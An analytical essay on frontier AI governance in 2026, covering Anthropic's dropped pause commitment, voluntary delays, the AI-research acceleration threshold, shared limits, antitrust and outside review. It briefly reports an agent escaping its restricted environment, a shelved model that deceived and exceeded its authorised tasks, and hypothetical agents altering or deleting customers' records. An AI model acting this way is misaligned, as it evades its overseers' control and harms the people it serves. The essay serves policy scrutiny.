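### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

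Anthropic ended its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, arguing mainly that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If it stopped for a year to build better safeguards while its competitors carried on, the least careful of them might end up with the most powerful models. Anthropic also argued that if it fell behind, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

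When Anthropic wrote the policy in 2023, it hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the necessary safeguards became too demanding for one developer. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened. Governments had shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth, and the company's own test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case for collective action. The research organisation RAND had also described its highest security level for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

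Anthropic could have formally kept the commitment by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected this option because loose definitions would undermine the spirit of the policy. That counts in the company's favour, since outsiders would have found loose definitions much harder to notice than the company openly backing away from the commitment.

According to GovAI, Anthropic also argues that if crossing a threshold forces a company to pause, the company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed it. A commitment that looks strict may then lead the company to measure less honestly. This argument applies to any expensive trigger. One remedy is to make the consequence milder, as Anthropic did. Another is to keep the pause and have someone outside the company do the measuring.

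Some commitments remain. Anthropic will delay development if it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors and the risk of catastrophe is significant. It has also promised a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and a company that is four months ahead on coding and one month behind on biology could argue either way.

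GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. Its view improved on closer study. It already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception in the old policy could have excused the company from doing so. GovAI concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it wouldn't keep. GovAI also valued the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals.

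GovAI still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. It thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. It also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In November 2026, Amodei published principles for AI legislation, which partly answer that criticism.

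Critics on LessWrong and elsewhere complained that Anthropic had let people believe its original pause commitment was binding. GovAI agreed that the company had given this impression and failed to correct it. An employee who joined Anthropic because of the commitment, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent, may have relied on a commitment much weaker than it seemed.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the share-offering documents that Anthropic was downplaying to investors both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. In his reading, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its competitors if this fails.

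Anthropic's collective-action argument against pausing alone is strong when the pause means a year without training new models, but much weaker for the short stops that most incidents call for. Suppose an agent starts altering customers' records and the company withdraws it for three days. Even if that agent earned all of the company's revenue, the direct loss would be about 3% of a quarter's income. Some customers might leave, but a competitor wouldn't gain a lasting lead in research. Anthropic could therefore have dropped the open-ended pause and kept a firm duty to restrict or replace a dangerous released model, and its argument doesn't explain why it had to drop both.

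### Delays that cost money

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed their own research for the sake of safety. Anthropic suspended live internet access, and OpenAI paused training for two weeks. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped its restricted environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company's statement that this came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI didn't publish the size of that cost.

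OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. Reuters reported the cancellation on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

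This is good evidence against the idea that OpenAI will release anything it can sell. The company had already paid for training, and the test results concerned the model's behaviour, where a threshold is easier to bend than one based on a simple count. OpenAI says stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases.

But the decision was easier than it may look. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for its decision. Demand was already straining OpenAI's computers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity. A company that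 can't serve everyone who wants its current model probably loses less by delaying the next one.

Plans to go public could make future delays harder. Anthropic filed for an offering in October. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that OpenAI had postponed its own offering until at least 2027 while it continued its safety work. This is some evidence that safety can still affect a major financial decision.

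Anthropic's ownership structure gives its managers some protection from impatient investors. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't simply vote out the managers because a pause hurt profits. The company must also balance shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose.

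Anthropic may face more pressure from its bills than from its investors, whom the founders can outvote. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If it had to pay that evenly over ten years, it would owe about $220 million a day whether or not it had a new model to sell.

The voluntary pauses affected training, testing and future releases, while the companies' main products stayed on sale. Anthropic did withdraw two commercial models in June, but the government forced it to. There is still very little evidence about how quickly either company would choose to withdraw a model that earned much of its revenue.

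### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met one of the most important thresholds in its scaling policy, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company meets this threshold if its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the normal rate, and if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further. The danger is that models could become much more capable before anyone has time to understand them.

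Anthropic can declare the threshold met either because it observes the doubling or because it expects it. It relied on expectation, citing future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains why this is sensible. By the time test scores show that research has accelerated, the research behind those scores has already happened. In a November 2 version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously identified an acceleration only after it happened.

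The November announcement was more cautious than Anthropic's public Risk Report in August, which put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". However, the company had also written a private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes it: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. At that speed, two years of normal progress would take about 12.2 months, less than a week longer than the limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold and that the public report understated the acceleration.

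The phrase "less than a factor of 2" may well have been true, which is a partial defence of Anthropic. The company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. But readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was, or that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. A factor of 1.97 would clearly not have been far enough below the threshold to satisfy Anthropic's 2025 rule.

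METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also criticised the previous report, which covered February 2026, for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk was very low. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's later study provided much better evidence but didn't settle the question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

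Since the interval includes 2, the benchmark alone can't show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. Researchers also disagreed about the wider evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published its study, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The outside review may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had already warned in its November 2 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

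The policy committed Anthropic to pursue relevant goals in its Safety Roadmap and report its progress in its Risk Reports, but didn't require the company to pause or slow down. The goals include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour, and starting ambitious security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company had completed a related goal a month earlier, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters.

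Version 2.2 of the policy was much stricter. If the pace of progress doubled, it required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which had to protect the weights from state-backed thieves. If Anthropic couldn't meet that standard in time, it would have had to pause or use its competitor exception. The current policy only recommends this level of security for the whole industry.

The definition of the threshold has also changed. In February, Anthropic compared its progress with the average pace from 2018 to 2024. It now uses the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. If that fastest pace was faster than the 2018–2024 average, a doubling is now harder to reach. The newer comparison may still be better science, because it separates the effect of AI from other causes of rapid progress.

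The episode fits GovAI's point about incentives. Anthropic declared a major threshold met based on a forecast, when doing so had relatively minor consequences for the company. It might have waited for firmer evidence if the declaration had forced it to stop training. The milder rule may have produced an earlier warning, but the warning has less effect.

The prospect of selling shares may even have helped the public, because companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors in a share offering, so their lawyers have reason to insist on candour. Zinner found the determination in the securities filing but no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that treats a threshold as important for investors should announce it as clearly to everyone else.

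### Shared limits and how to measure them

If competition makes companies unwilling to pause alone, the obvious remedy is for the leading companies to accept the same limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

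The proposed measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that come next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor scores 1. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's published scores started near 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and have since dropped below 0.8. These must be on a different scale, probably a logarithmic one, because ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1.

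Perplexity is attractive because it takes little compute to calculate and has kept falling as models have gained new skills. But companies would have to use the same text, and a company could cheat by training on that text. The score mostly reflects the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Later reinforcement learning or a new tool can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity at all. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants to combine it with other measurements.

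The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Even a complete version would mainly limit the development of new models, and wouldn't cover what a company should do when a model below the limit starts deleting customers' files.

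Stanciuc reports that Altman has said no company should let its safety depend on what its competitors do. This is in some tension with the competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which still allows that. Removing the clause would be an easy way for OpenAI to show that it means what Altman said, and it wouldn't need anyone else's agreement.

Critics also doubt that the companies should set the pace themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader can benefit from a rule that slows everyone, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a good reason for someone outside the companies to choose the limits.

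### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell. If four companies agree to delay their best models by six months, their customers have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement as illegal even if the companies' motive was safety.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, arguing that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs have a difficult case if they can show only that executives said similar things, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough. But Siddiqui reported a week before the suit that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating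 a voluntary pause with other companies. Private discussions between competitors would help the plaintiffs much more than public essays.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. Their caution is understandable, because a broad exemption could let companies delay cheaper products or keep out new competitors and call it a safety measure.

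A law that imposed the same limits on every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves. Huamani and Chan describe President Trump's opposition to a slowdown as one of the main obstacles, so a federal law looks unlikely soon. Antitrust law is still a poor excuse for lacking incident triggers, because a company can decide by itself to stop any agent that reaches the internet without permission, and can publish the rule for others to copy.

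### Reviewers and employees

Outside reviewers can make it harder for a company to bend its own rules, as METR's criticism of the August report shows, but the terms they work under matter a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism before anyone asks.

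METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material from the study of AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, since publishing a faster training method could speed up the race that the review is meant to make safer. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

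Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check could have shown whether safety's share was shrinking as commercial pressure grew. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A law could reduce reviewers' dependence on developers by requiring developers to admit qualified reviewers and letting a regulator decide on disputed redactions.

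Employees see more than reviewers do, and they don't need to be invited in. According to Huamani and Chan, the industry leaders' calls in September for a slowdown came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning. But few people will give up a job to report a problem, so employees need protection while they stay. Anthropic publishes a policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its scaling policy.

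California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. A sales engineer who learns that her company kept a faulty agent running to save a contract would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law. Neither law prevents a company from weakening its own rules, and an employee can't report a breach of a promise the company has already dropped.

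### How to tell learning from erosion

When a company changes a rule, outsiders should first check what it knew at the time. A company that raises a threshold two years before any model is likely to reach it has little to gain immediately, but one that does so a week before a release should have to explain what it learned that week. The narrowing of ASL-3 security does badly on this test. Anthropic's February rewrite does somewhat better because the company explained its reasons in detail, although it made the change as its models approached levels where the old rules would have been expensive to follow.

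The timing of many rule changes is more informative than the timing of one. Suppose a company releases three major models a year, so about a quarter of the year falls within 30 days before a release. If it loosens its rules eight times, chance alone would put at least six of those changes in these periods only about 0.4% of the time. Such a pattern wouldn't prove bad faith, since companies review their rules before a release. But if the company mostly loosens rules before releases and tightens them at other times, routine review becomes a less convincing explanation.

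A company could also apply its old and new rules to the same past alerts. Suppose 5 of 20 alerts turned out to be real dangers, and the old rule would have stopped 15 runs, including all 5 dangerous ones. If the new rule stops 8 runs and still catches all 5, the company has probably learned to avoid false alarms. If it catches only 3, the rule is weaker, even if it is more convenient. OpenAI could publish such a comparison with its rewritten framework, starting with the June 27 alert.

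These checks are possible only if the old wording remains available. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with the changes marked, and keeps an archive of completed or altered Roadmap goals with their original target dates. It deserves credit for this, because these records make the company easier to criticise than one that replaces a web page without notice.

A company's response to a trigger on its best-selling model, while competitors kept selling theirs, would be strong evidence of whether commercial pressure weakens triggers. Commercial pressure would look manageable if the company restricted the model within its own deadline and changed the rule only after the investigation. If it instead decided that same week that the threshold had been too strict, outsiders would have good reason to distrust its other triggers.
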